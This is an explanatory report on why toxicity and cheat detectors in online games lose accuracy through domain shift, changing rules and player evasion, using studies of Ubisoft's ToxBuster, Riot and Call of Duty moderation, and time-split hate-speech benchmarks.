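# Why automated toxicity and cheat detection in games loses accuracy: domain shift and strategic evasion

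## How do games detect abuse and cheating, and what can change after a detector is trained?

Some players of online multiplayer games insult or threaten others, or run forbidden software that helps them win. Game companies look for both kinds of misconduct automatically, often with detectors, which are trained classifiers that score a chat line, a player or a match and flag it when the score passes a threshold. A detector learns from past cases that people have labelled as violations or as harmless. Its accuracy tends to fall after a company starts using it because of domain shift, a difference between the data it learned from and the data it now scores. This difference arises partly because games, slang and rules change, and partly because abusers and cheaters alter their behaviour to avoid detection. Companies respond mainly with retraining, which means training the detector again on newer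 labelled cases, and with human review, in which people judge individual cases.

Large studios receive too many player reports to review them all by hand. Riot Games, which makes League of Legends and Valorant, received about 240 million a month in 2021, according to its *An Update on Player Dynamics*. To review them all, every employee would have to get through about six reports a minute all year and do nothing else. *Challenges in moderating disruptive player behavior in online competitive action games* (Kocielnik, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines one week of reports from Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II in February 2023. Human moderators reviewed about 14% of them, and only about 8% of the reviewed reports required any action.

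### The main kinds of detector

The first detectors were keyword filters, which involve no training. The studio writes a list of forbidden words and the filter compares each message with it. AccelByte's *Chat profanity filters*, the manual for a commercial game server package, shows how a studio adds exceptions, so that a ban on "ass" does not block "mass". Players can get past a simple list by changing the spelling of a word. In *Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Online Games*, Märtens, Shen and colleagues (2015) studied chat from the strategy game DotA and wrote a rule that matched any word built from the same set of letters as a listed insult. The rule caught 224 ways of writing "noob", a taunt for an unskilled player, but could not tell an insult from an apology such as "sry, I am such a noob - lol". The paper concludes that a toxicity detector needs context as well as words. Studios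 still use filters for words they will not accept in any context. Dinh (2023), in */dev*, Riot's developer blog, describes a League of Legends feature that blocks such a message before it is sent and mutes the sender.

Language models score a whole line, often together with the chat before it, as Ubisoft's ToxBuster does. Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025), in *Unified Game Moderation*, trained one version of ToxBuster for two games and put a marker at the start of each input to show which game the chat came from. In production, the model identifies an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour merits a sanction. Switching to machine-learning models let Riot act on over 15 times as much disruptive text, according to Dinh. Game chat is hard for a general-purpose model to classify because players type while playing. Jia (2026), in *In-game Toxic Detection*, points to very short lines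 full of abbreviations and jargon. Methods that use little compute also combine well with those that use more. For example, the moderation system in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) puts a simple filter in front of its trained classifiers.

For voice chat, the usual method is to turn speech into text and run a text classifier on the transcript, as *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024) notes. Transcription errors therefore carry over into the classifier's input. ToxMod, which Call of Duty has used since August 2023, combines the transcribed words with emotion, volume and intention, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025). It files a report with a type and a severity rating, and Activision, the publisher, decides on the penalty, according to PC Gamer's *Call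 of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat*.

Cheat detection uses different evidence, including scans of the player's own computer while the game runs. Many scanners include a kernel driver, a program that runs with the operating system's own privileges. The driver looks for signatures of known cheats much as antivirus software looks for known viruses, a method explained in Rutgers University's malware course notes, *Part 1*. In April 2026 Rocket League (2026) made one of these systems, Easy Anti-Cheat, compulsory for online play on PC. Client-side scans are inherently vulnerable because the cheater controls the machine. Cheat makers disguise their code, obtain higher privileges than the scanner, or read the game's memory from separate hardware. Activision introduced new checks for that last method with Modern Warfare 4.

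Behavioural detection finds cheaters from how they play, using records on the company's server that a cheater cannot edit. *XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) does this for shooting games using two numbers, the vertical and horizontal angles of the player's view. It takes a window of 96 ticks (a tick is the game's smallest unit of time) around each kill and computes how fast the aim moved, how it accelerated and how sharply it turned. A neural network scores these windows, and a second model combines the scores into one verdict per player per match. Behavioural detection also covers misconduct that involves no cheating software. For example, Riot uses a model with seven data points to separate "intentional feeding", dying on purpose to help the other team, from playing badly.

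### Threshold, precision, recall and base rate

Somebody has to choose the score above which a detector flags a case. Raising this threshold flags fewer innocent players but misses more guilty ones. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly violations, and recall is the share of true violations that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are truly violations. A studio that bans automatically will usually want very high precision and accept lower recall. In *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023), the ToxBuster detector flagged just over 41% of the players whom others had reported for their chat, at a threshold that gave 99.9% precision. Some of the players it did not flag may have done nothing wrong.

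With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, the formula is:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

A hypothetical game with 1,000,000 players a day, 1% of whom cheat, has 10,000 cheaters and 990,000 honest players. The table shows how one detector deteriorates in this game.

| State of the detector | Cheaters flagged | Cheaters missed | Honest players flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
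| Recall 90%, false positive rate 0.5% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,950 | about 65% |
| Recall falls to 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,950 | about 55% |
| Recall 60%, false positive rate rises to 1% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 9,900 | about 38% |

Even in the first row, more than a third of the flagged players are innocent, because the detector wrongly flags one honest player in 200 and honest players outnumber cheaters 99 to 1. In the last row, a studio that banned everyone flagged would punish far more honest players than cheaters, because recall is lower and the false positive rate is half a percentage point higher.

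Published figures do not always follow these definitions. Zhang and colleagues report that XGuardian has a recall of up to 90.7% and a false positive rate of 4.1%. But their false positive rate is one minus precision, and they average each metric over cheaters and honest players using class weights, so 4.1% is not the share of honest players that XGuardian flags.

### Three kinds of domain shift

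First, the inputs can change while the rules stay the same. Märtens and colleagues identified about 10,000 distinct game terms in DotA chat, such as "ursa" and "bkb". A patch that adds a character or an item brings words into chat that were not in the training data, and a patch that changes a weapon's recoil changes how honest players move their aim. Moving to another game changes the inputs even more. Yang and colleagues prepared for this by reserving a marker for games the model has not seen, but the model learns nothing from that marker in training.

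Second, the base rate can change. David Andrews, who heads game security for Call of Duty, acknowledges that professionals and streamers at the top of ranked play meet more cheaters than the average player does, according to GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (2026). A detector with the same recall and false positive rate in all matches will have higher precision in those matches than elsewhere. A drop in the base rate can also look like a failing detector. Suppose that in the example above the number of cheaters drops by a third, to 6,667, while the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same. It will flag 6,000 cheaters and 4,967 honest players, for a precision of about 55%. These numbers are almost the same as in the second row of the table, where the detector had lost a third of its recall, so a studio that looks only at its flagged cases cannot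 tell the two situations apart.

Base rates also depend on which cases are counted. In the week that Kocielnik and colleagues studied, the share of reviewed reports that needed action fell from 9.8% on Monday to 5.9% on Sunday, so a detector trained on Monday's reviewed reports would have received a different mix by the weekend. Over the same days, the share of reports that moderators reviewed rose from 11% to 17%, while the share of all reports that ended in action stayed close to 1%. The rate among reviewed reports probably fell because the additional reports moderators reviewed included few real offences, rather than because players behaved better.

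Third, the right label for the same input can change, which is called concept shift. Ubisoft's toxic categories change as business rules and legislation do. Yang and colleagues describe one revision that split threats into life-threatening and other threats and gave sexual content and harassment a category of its own. Changes in penalties can also change the right label. In a */dev* post on abusive chat, Riot Games announced that from patch 26.5 in 2026, hate speech and threats of violence in League of Legends would bring a gameplay ban instead of a chat ban. For a detector whose task is to pick out messages that deserve a gameplay ban, the right label for the same threat changed with that patch. Unlike the other two kinds of shift, concept shift makes labels from before the change wrong, so adding more of them makes a detector worse.

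These three changes often happen together. A new game can bring new words, a different share of abusive players and a different code of conduct, and a drop in precision alone does not show which of these caused it.

### Undirected and strategic change

These categories describe what changed in the data but not why. Some change is undirected, meaning that nobody aims it at the detector. For example, players coin slang because it is quick or funny, a sequel attracts a younger audience, or a legislature redefines harassment. Other change is strategic, meaning that someone alters the detector's input to get a better verdict. In Wild Rift, the mobile version of League of Legends, Riot's check for absent players used to test only whether a player was making any inputs. Some players learned to pass it without really playing, and Riot added layers to test whether the inputs were useful, "not just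 moving forward".

Cheaters have more elaborate options. Zhang and colleagues describe a player using a wallhack, a cheat that reveals opponents through walls, who turns off the highlighted figures and keeps only the positions on the small map to look like an ordinary player with good instincts. Other cheaters switch their software on only after they have fallen behind. TechSpot (2026), in *Activision says the global video game cheat market could be worth $13.8 billion*, reports an estimate by the security firm Intorqa that cheats bring in between $5.1 billion and $13.8 billion a year. Even the lower figure would pay for a good deal of engineering. However, Activision, which cited the estimate, has an interest in a large number, and the wide range suggests that the true figure is poorly known.

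Strategic evasion is a response to the detector, whereas slang would change at much the same speed without one. The studio can therefore use old data to measure how quickly changes in slang reduce accuracy, and schedule retraining to match. But data collected before launch contain no attempts to fool the new detector, so a test on those data will overstate how well it performs once players have had time to react. Retraining may provoke further evasion, which the theory of strategic classification models by assuming that players weigh a better verdict against what they must do to get it.

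Andrews says that every ban can also give cheat developers feedback about how Activision detected their software, which helps them repair it. A studio must therefore choose between banning a cheater at once, which may reveal how it detects cheats, and waiting, which leaves the cheater in other people's matches. Changes in slang don't force this choice. Andrews used to put more weight on large waves of bans but now prefers to keep cheaters out beforehand and remove the rest quickly.

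Ordinary drift is difficult to tell from deliberate evasion using the data alone. "Noonb" could be a typo made in the middle of a fight or an attempt to get past a filter, and the letter rule of Märtens and colleagues caught it without showing which it was. Timing and account history give some help, because there is no reason to expect ordinary drift to begin just after a wave of bans or to be concentrated among accounts that the studio has already punished.

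Low rates of repeat cheating are also hard to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues found that moderators caught only 0.25% of punished cheaters cheating again in the following month, while 16% to 18% of players punished for offensive chat or names were caught reoffending. They interpreted this as a sign that removing cheaters from the leaderboard works well. That may be right, but the rate would also be low if cheaters came back with better-hidden software or on new accounts.

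## How much accuracy does a toxicity detector lose when it moves to another game?

In 2023, Ubisoft published the fullest measurement of this loss, testing ToxBuster on chat from three games and comments from news sites. Scores fell by one to four points on a 100-point scale when the detector moved between Ubisoft's two games, and by four to thirteen when it moved between those games and Dota 2. Most of the chat lines scored were harmless, so the loss on abusive lines alone could be considerably larger.

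### Why game chat misleads detectors built for other text

In the data for *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, the average chat line has 2.4 words in Dota 2, 3.2 in the team shooter Rainbow Six Siege and 4.0 in the melee game For Honor, while the average news comment has 55. A detector trained on comments, where it can use several sentences at once, often has only one word to work with in a line of chat.

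A phrase may have a different meaning in a game. Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, classified chat from World of Tanks, where "kill that Tiger" is a request to shoot a tank and "kill yourself" is a threat. Ubisoft's *Large Language Models for Toxicity Detection* (2025) cites "go to the kitchen", which the company wants ToxBuster to treat as strategy instead of inappropriate language.

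Words that look harmless can also be insults. *CONDA* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021) labels 44,869 messages from 1,921 Dota 2 matches and classes about 2,900 of them as implicitly toxic, meaning the insult does not show in the words themselves. "Ez", short for "easy", occurs 1,932 times in that group, because it tells the other team they were no challenge. "Gg", for "good game", occurs 3,735 times in harmless messages and 408 times in toxic ones, where it can be sarcastic. Some insults make sense only if you have read the line before. "Not a good pudg" contains no toxic word, but it followed "worst hookshot ever" and mocked how someone had played a character.

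People who do not play the game also find these lines hard to judge. In a trial round, four annotators who played games agreed slightly more (a kappa of 0.785, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) than the same four plus two non-players (0.755). Despite the small difference, Weld and colleagues used only players for the full dataset. Even players disagree when they see the same words in different matches. In the World of Tanks data, 340 distinct messages carry conflicting labels, and their repetitions make up 17% of the training set.

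### How general-purpose tools did

Ubisoft made ToxBuster by training BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to label each word of a chat line. ToxBuster reads the line together with as much of the preceding chat as fits into 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each line, its input also includes which player typed it, which team that player is on, and whether the message went to the team or to everyone.

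To measure the benefit, Ubisoft's team used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers computed an F1 score for each category of line, including the harmless one, and averaged the scores, weighted by the number of lines in each category. On Siege, this weighted F1 rose from 77.4 without context to 81.7 with chat history, and to 83.3 when speaker information was added. The full model gained about three points on For Honor but only half a point on Dota 2. The researchers suggest that the Dota 2 data may explain the smaller gain, because they contain only messages sent to everyone and the original labels covered merged lines. A detector that relies on context can therefore lose part of its advantage in a game with less complete chat records.

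The four datasets differ in more than their subject:

| Dataset | Year | Matches or comment threads | Lines | Toxic lines | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Six Siege | 2021 | 1,392 | 95,612 | 32.1% | Word by word, eight toxic categories |
| For Honor | 2022 | 5,340 | 99,371 | 21.2% | Word by word, eight toxic categories |
| Dota 2 | 2017 | 1,921 | 62,483 | 23.9% | Whole message, explicitly or implicitly toxic |
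| Civil Comments (news sites) | 2018 | 65,148 | 131,319 | 8.0% | Whole comment, toxic or not |

The shares of toxic lines in the Siege and For Honor data are higher than in ordinary play because Ubisoft oversampled matches with a lot of chat or a reported player.

Ubisoft also ran three general-purpose tools on these data: CleanSpeak, a commercial keyword-based filter; Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw; and Detoxify, an open model trained on Civil Comments. Their F1 was between 37 and 40 on Siege and between 49 and 57 on For Honor. On Dota 2 it was only 5.6, 2.0 and 5.8, because they found just 1% to 3% of the toxic lines.

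The study compares these scores with ToxBuster's 84.5 on Dota 2, but the metrics differ. The tools' scores match an F1 for toxic lines only, whereas ToxBuster's is a weighted average determined mostly by the harmless lines. A detector that flagged nothing on Dota 2 would have a weighted F1 of about 66.

Slang probably doesn't explain all of the near-failure either. Three common swear words occur 1,946 times in the messages that Weld and colleagues classed as explicitly toxic. Ubisoft's version of the data has 14,942 toxic lines, so a profanity filter with no Dota 2 vocabulary could have found up to 13% of them, but CleanSpeak found 3%. Only 11% of the lines that Perspective flagged were toxic, a smaller share than random flagging would have produced. The tools' settings or the preparation of the data probably account for some of the result.

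Guragain and colleagues found a different kind of failure in World of Tanks, where a model already trained on general toxic text did worse than plain BERT. The model, Detoxify's toxic-bert, had a macro F1 (which weights every category equally, however rare) of 0.315, compared with 0.544 for plain BERT. Recall was similar, at 0.55 for toxic-bert and 0.58 for plain BERT, but toxic-bert's precision was only 0.32, compared with 0.53. This fits their explanation that toxic-bert associates ordinary game terms with abuse. However, they froze toxic-bert's main layers and trained only a small classifier on top, so some of the gap may come from the training method.

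Nobody can reliably repeat Ubisoft's test of Perspective, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a change log (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). In one case outside games, a later version labelled 49% fewer of the same text prompts as toxic. Perspective is still running in December 2026, but it ends on December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw accepted new requests for access only until February.

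Newer general-purpose language models may lose less accuracy in a new game than these tools do. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) gave Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, written definitions of toxicity and no training examples. On 100 messages from viewers of game streams, its average agreement with three human raters (kappa 0.53) was close to their agreement with one another (0.55). That is a small sample, and stream chat is not in-game chat. Computing time is another obstacle, since Phi-4 needed about 306 hours on four professional graphics cards to label some 17 million messages, or roughly 16 a second.

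### Training on one game and testing on another

To measure transfer directly, Ubisoft's team trained ToxBuster on each of four datasets and tested each version on all four, with every line labeled only as toxic or non-toxic. The scores appear to be weighted F1 again, because the Civil Comments figure of 95.47 also appears among the study's weighted averages. The last row below shows the score for a detector that flags nothing, calculated from the share of toxic lines in each dataset.

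| Trained on | Tested on Siege | Tested on For Honor | Tested on Dota 2 | Tested on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siege | 85.38 | 88.65 | 77.70 | 59.88 |
| For Honor | 81.79 | 89.60 | 81.62 | 42.27 |
| Dota 2 | 72.81 | 85.54 | 85.14 | 89.75 |
| Civil Comments | 67.49 | 75.77 | 81.88 | 95.47 |
| Flags nothing | 55.0 | 69.4 | 65.8 | 88.2 |

A detector can score higher on a new game than on the one it was trained on. The detector trained on Siege scored 88.65 on For Honor and 85.38 on Siege. For Honor is the easier test, since the detector trained there scored 89.60 and a detector that flags nothing would score 69.4. The useful comparison for a studio is with a detector trained on the new game. By that measure, the Siege detector lost 0.95 points on For Honor, and the For Honor detector lost 3.59 points on Siege.

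The losses look larger when measured against the last row, a detector that flags nothing. On For Honor, the detector trained on that game scored only 20.2 points above this baseline. The detector trained on news comments scored 75.77 there, losing 13.8 of those 20.2 points. On Siege, the Dota 2 detector lost 12.6 of the 30.4 points gained by training on Siege itself. On Dota 2, the Siege detector lost 7.4 of 19.3 points, more than a third.

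### Age of the data or something else?

Ubisoft's team concludes that how well a detector transfers depends on when the data was written as well as on its domain. Its main evidence is that the detector trained on Dota 2 did much better on Civil Comments than the detectors trained on Siege or For Honor. The Dota 2 and Civil Comments datasets date from 2017 and 2018, and the Siege and For Honor datasets from 2021 and 2022, so the team attributes the difference to changes in toxic language.

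The table does not support this well. The Dota 2 detector scored 89.75 on Civil Comments, only 1.6 points above the score for flagging nothing, so it may have recognised very little of the abuse there. The Siege and For Honor detectors scored far below the score for flagging nothing, which means they flagged many harmless comments. One possible reason is that Ubisoft's annotators marked individual toxic words in the training data, and a detector that looks for toxic words has many more chances to find one in a 55-word comment than in a three-word line of chat.

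The datasets also fall into the same two groups by labeling as they do by date. Siege and For Honor share a publisher, a set of categories and an annotation method, while Dota 2 and Civil Comments both have one label for each whole message. Spam makes up 36% of the toxic lines in Siege and 11% in For Honor, but the Dota 2 labels have no category for it. A Dota 2 detector would therefore miss much of the spam in Siege whatever year its data came from, and Siege is where it did worst. Genre and platform differ as well. The 2018 news-comment detector and the 2022 For Honor detector scored almost the same on Dota 2 (81.88 and 81.62), which could mean that age matters little, or that the older detector's advantage in age offset its disadvantage in domain.

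Separating these causes would require chat from several years of one game, all labelled under the same rules. The closest tests track how well hate speech models perform on social media from year to year.

### How much abuse differs between games

Ubisoft's scores also don't show the effect of the base rate, because the share of toxic lines in each test set is fixed and partly reflects how the company chose the matches. The Twitch study by Fuchs and colleagues gives an idea of how much the rate varies. They labelled 20.2 million viewer messages from 4,452 streams between June 2024 and November 2025, and Phi-4 classed 2.4% of them as toxic. Among four genres, the rate was 3.2% for multiplayer battle arenas such as Dota 2, 3.1% for single-player shooters, 2.1% for multiplayer shooters and 2.0% for sports games.

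Toxicity rates varied more between individual games than between genres, from 0.74% for Minecraft to 3.96% for Red Dead Redemption II. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% in every game would have a precision of about 73% at the rate for League of Legends (3.34%), 62% at the rate for Counter-Strike 2 (1.96%) and 37% at the rate for Minecraft, even if it understood the slang of all three equally well. It would flag about ten harmless lines per thousand in each game, but in Minecraft these would outnumber the toxic lines it caught.

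The kind of abuse also changes between games. Aggression, which includes threats and incitement to violence, was the main label for 34% of toxic messages in single-player shooter streams and 12% in multiplayer shooter streams. The mix of abuse differed significantly between nearly every pair of games, but not between Counter-Strike 2 and Valorant, which are similar competitive shooters. This suggests that a studio borrowing a detector should look for one from a closely related game, and that a shared genre is a weaker guide. However, the study covers only two games per genre, and its messages come from spectators. Twitch and the streamers had also already deleted some messages, so a low rate of abuse may reflect strict moderation.

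### Adapting a detector to a new game

The most direct remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing detector on labelled lines from the new game. Ubisoft's team trained two detectors on increasing amounts of For Honor chat, one starting from general-purpose BERT and the other from the finished Siege detector. The figures are weighted averages on the same 20,339 test lines.

| For Honor lines used in training | Starting from BERT: precision / recall | Starting from the Siege detector: precision / recall |
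|---|---|---|
| 0 | not tested | 84.1 / 85.8 |
| 691 | 76.5 / 81.4 | 84.0 / 85.2 |
| 25,448 | 84.2 / 85.2 | 85.0 / 85.4 |
| 62,528 | 84.9 / 85.6 | 85.2 / 85.9 |

The Siege detector nearly matched a detector trained on 62,528 For Honor lines, though it had trained on none. Three annotators labeled each of those lines, and all of them had to be active players of the game. Fine-tuning the Siege detector on the full set added about one point of precision and almost no recall. The study's text gives the fine-tuned detector a 1.5% advantage in precision over one that started from BERT, but the table gives 0.35 points, which is within the variation between runs.

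These averages could hide a serious loss of accuracy on the worst abuse. Even a detector trained on For Honor found only 46% of the lines with hate and harassment, 27% of the threats and 20% of the extremist lines. These three categories make up about 5% of the chat, so if a transferred detector missed every such line, its weighted recall would drop by only about two points. The table is therefore good evidence that accuracy on ordinary insults and harmless lines carries over from Siege to For Honor, but it provides very little evidence about threats.

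When Yang and colleagues combined Ubisoft's detectors for two games into one, they used macro F1, which makes rare categories count. The difference is large. One of their detectors has a weighted F1 of 82 on the first game and a macro F1 of 45. Averaged over both games, the results were:

- separate detectors for each game: 40.8
- one detector trained on the pooled data: 42.5
- the pooled detector with a marker for the game: 43.2
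- the pooled detector with further training on the first game: 43.4

Most of the improvement over separate detectors came from pooling the data. The marker added 0.7 points, less than the typical variation between runs, and replacing it with the marker for an unknown game lowered the score by only 0.1 points. This last result does not show how the detector would do on a third game, because both test games were in the training data, although Yang and colleagues take it as a sign that the method generalises across games. Pooling leaves Ubisoft with one model to maintain, but adding a game still means labelling some of its chat and retraining.

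Labels are the main expense, and old ones may follow different rules. Yang and colleagues tried to reuse existing labels using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They took 15 public datasets of human-labelled abusive text, mostly from social media, and reduced each label to toxic or non-toxic. GPT-4o-mini then classified every line the same way and assigned one of Ubisoft's categories to the toxic ones. The team kept only the lines where the model's toxicity label matched the original annotators'. Processing about 240,000 lines cost an estimated $23.

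One test of the method used Ubisoft chat that three annotators had labelled unanimously. Where the model and the annotators agreed that a line was toxic, the weighted F1 for the exact category was 79. After Ubisoft revised its categories, the score fell to 67 with the same prompt and settings. The model still told toxic from harmless lines about as well as before, so the new rules mainly made it worse at naming the type of abuse. The filter also removes difficult cases, and it discarded between 10% and 69% of each dataset. A detector trained on the remaining lines learns from unusually clear examples and, for most datasets, a higher share of toxic lines than the original contained.

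The multilingual detector trained on this material had uneven results on real game chat. For each game and language, one fluent annotator checked 450 lines that the team had sampled according to the detector's own predictions. Macro F1 was 57 and 59 for German in the two games, 36 and 45 for French, 39 and 45 for Russian, and 33 and 48 for Portuguese. Japanese, tested in one game, scored 19, and most of the sampled chat was adversarial or translated text rather than normal Japanese. German scored above the English benchmark of 45, but that benchmark comes from a different kind of test set. Supporting more languages also lowered macro F1 on the two games' original test data, from 43.2 with the English model to 41.0 with the multilingual one.

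Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is domain-adaptive pretraining, in which a model is first trained to predict hidden words in a large amount of unlabelled chat from the game, so that it learns the game's vocabulary. Yang and colleagues tried this with a week of chat from their two games, and it raised the multilingual model's macro F1 by only 0.25 points. Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Game Chat*, also inserted special tokens that identify the player and the team, both in pretraining and in the later training on labelled data. Their method consistently outperformed strong baselines on Dota 2 and Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III, with only about 100 labelled matches. At the 33 to 69 lines per match in Ubisoft's Dota 2 and Siege data, that would be some 3,000 to 7,000 lines, compared with 62,528 in the For Honor experiment.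 The method still requires people who know the new game to label some of its chat.

Guragain and colleagues say that moving their World of Tanks system to another game requires replacing even less, only a list of the game's vehicles, maps and roles. The system uses two language models and applies hand-written rules to the lines on which they disagree, about 6% of the total. The rules use the list to work out whether an insult targets a player or a tank, and they helped raise macro F1 from 0.603 to 0.644. But the team tested the system only on World of Tanks, and the two language models were also trained on that game's chat.

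## How quickly does a toxicity detector go out of date as language and rules change?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how quickly toxicity detectors go out of date on game chat. The closest work, Ubisoft's *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, advises studios to train on up-to-date game chat, but its datasets come from different games as well as different years, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time. Existing tests use social media posts and online comments. Over several years, some detectors lost less than one point of F1 (on a 100-point scale), while others lost 17 or more, mostly because people had started writing about new topics. Rule changes act faster because they make some labels wrong on the day they take effect.

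### How words change

The simplest change is a new word, such as "long covid" or "doomscrolling", both examples from the early 2020s given in *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025). A detector trained before such a word appeared has to infer its meaning from the rest of the message, which is harder in game chat because the average line has only two to four words.

Old words also take on new meanings. "Gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult in Britain. The detector has already learned the harmless meaning, and the spelling doesn't show that the meaning has changed. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of slang on Reddit, reports that language models also have difficulty with slang that reuses existing words, because they must work out the intended meaning from the surrounding conversation.

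A word that gains an offensive meaning usually keeps its old one, so blocking the word also blocks harmless uses. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 English words that gained a derogatory sense and kept a harmless one, including "snowflake", "karen", "ratchet" and "curry". The team started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive words and kept those that have both an offensive and a neutral definition in Wiktionary and that occur both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then used Google's Gemini 3 models to assess each remaining word twice, once as an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one, and looked for words on which the two assessments differed.

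The list is probably far from complete, since single runs of the two Gemini models agreed on only about 5% of the words they picked. It also cannot show how quickly a word changes, because the two collections are 37 years apart. The team did not test any detector on the list.

A word can become more offensive while still referring to the same thing. Di Bonaventura and colleagues mention terms for Asian people that grew more hostile during the coronavirus pandemic. Slurs can also become less offensive when the people they target reclaim them. Many LGBT people call themselves "queer", but others still use the word as an insult, so the right label depends on who is speaking and to whom. The 19 words include no such case, which Franzese and colleagues attribute to their source, older newspapers that rarely printed abuse.

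### When the studio changes the rules

A rule change can make a detector less accurate even if players keep writing the same things. Suppose a game has 1,000 violations a day, and its detector flags 900 of them along with 100 harmless lines, so precision and recall are both 90%. If the studio bans a kind of taunt that it used to allow, and this adds 250 violations that the detector misses, recall drops to 72% (900 of 1,250) and precision stays the same. If the studio instead stops punishing mild swearing, which made up 200 of the 1,000 violations and 180 of the 900 caught, precision drops to 72% (720 of 1,000) and recall stays the same.

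How many old labels a studio can reuse depends on how it revises its categories. If it merges two, a script can convert the labels, but if it splits one, as Ubisoft did with threats, somebody has to reread the old lines, because the label "threat" does not show whether the threat was against someone's life. GPT-4o-mini scored lower after Ubisoft's revision, which suggests that revised categories also cause problems for language models that label text for a studio.

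Researchers generally label all the years of a dataset under one set of guidelines, so tests on posts from different years measure only the accuracy lost to changes in language and topic. If a studio also revises its code of conduct, its detector will lose more accuracy than these tests indicate.

### Tests on dated posts

The standard way to test a detector is to shuffle the labelled posts, train on most of them and test on the rest. The test posts come from the same weeks as the training posts, so the score can't show whether the detector becomes less accurate over time. In *Time of your hate*, Florio, Basile and Patti (2020) found that AlBERTo, an Italian model based on BERT, was highly sensitive to the time between its training and test data.

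*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared random and chronological splits of five datasets. In the chronological split, the model trained on the earliest 70% of posts and was tested on the latest 15%, with the same share of abusive posts in each. F1 was 16.9 points lower with the chronological split than with the random one for English tweets spanning 33 months, and 9.7 points lower for Italian tweets spanning 26 months. The drop was less than one point for ten days of English tweets, ten months of Spanish tweets and eight years of Chinese posts.

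The Chinese result shows that time alone does not make a detector obsolete, and Jin and colleagues attribute the losses mostly to new topics. Many of the latest abusive tweets in the 33-month dataset attacked contestants on My Kitchen Rules, an Australian cooking show that hardly appears in the earlier tweets. The best detector found 84% of the abusive tweets in the shuffled test and 40% in the dated one. The loss was probably exaggerated because the show was one of the search terms used to collect the tweets. The Chinese posts came from searches for general terms such as "gender discrimination". In a game, a new character or a quarrel between well-known players could have a similar effect.

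The pandemic was a larger shock of the same kind. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) reports that the F1 of comment moderation models fell by up to 31 points on text written after their training data. It fell little or not at all on text older than the training data, perhaps because new stories reuse the vocabulary of old ones.

A detector may score lower on posts from some years because those posts are harder to classify, even if it is not out of date. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, labelled 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. A model trained on other tweets, from 2020 to early 2023, averaged a macro F1 of 86.9 on the tweets from 2020 to 2022 and 60.1 on those from 2013 to 2015. A model trained on all ten years also did worse on the early tweets, scoring 69.4 against 85.5 on the later ones. Its gap was about 16 points, compared with about 27 for the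 first model, so about 11 points might come from the distance in time. GPT-5, which had no training examples from any year, had a gap of 25 points.

One possible reason is that the early tweets contain less hate. Bokaei and colleagues report 5.9% for the earliest year and 15.6% for the peak year. These must be shares of all the hateful tweets in the dataset, since 31% of the tweets are hateful overall. That means about 18% of the tweets from the earliest year and 48% of those from the peak year are hateful.

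### Yearly scores for 20 models

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, without training them on any of the posts. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, and none was newer than GPT-4o, released in 2024. When the team scored each year separately, most models were worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones on newer posts. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on the hateful label fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The team argues that models rely too much on older associations between words and so fail to recognise newer ones.

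F1 on the hateful label also falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if the model works exactly as before. The paper gives no yearly shares, but they follow from the scores of FLAN-T5-small, a small Google model that never called a post hateful. For a model like that, F1 on the harmless label depends only on the base rate b:

F1 = 2 × (1 − b) / (2 − b)

| Year | Hateful share (calculated) | FLAN-T5-small, F1 on harmless posts | GPT-4o, F1 on harmless posts | GPT-4o, F1 on hateful posts |
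|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 50% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 2018 | about 38% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 2019 | about 33% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2020 | about 32% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 2021 | about 30% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 2022 | about 29% | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

FLAN-T5-small's score on harmless posts rose by 16 points even though the model gave the same answer every time. The share of hateful posts also fell in the larger collection from which these posts came. Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) labelled 15,000 comments for that collection in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*, and the share of attacks among them fell from 51.9% in 2017 to 38.7% in 2022.

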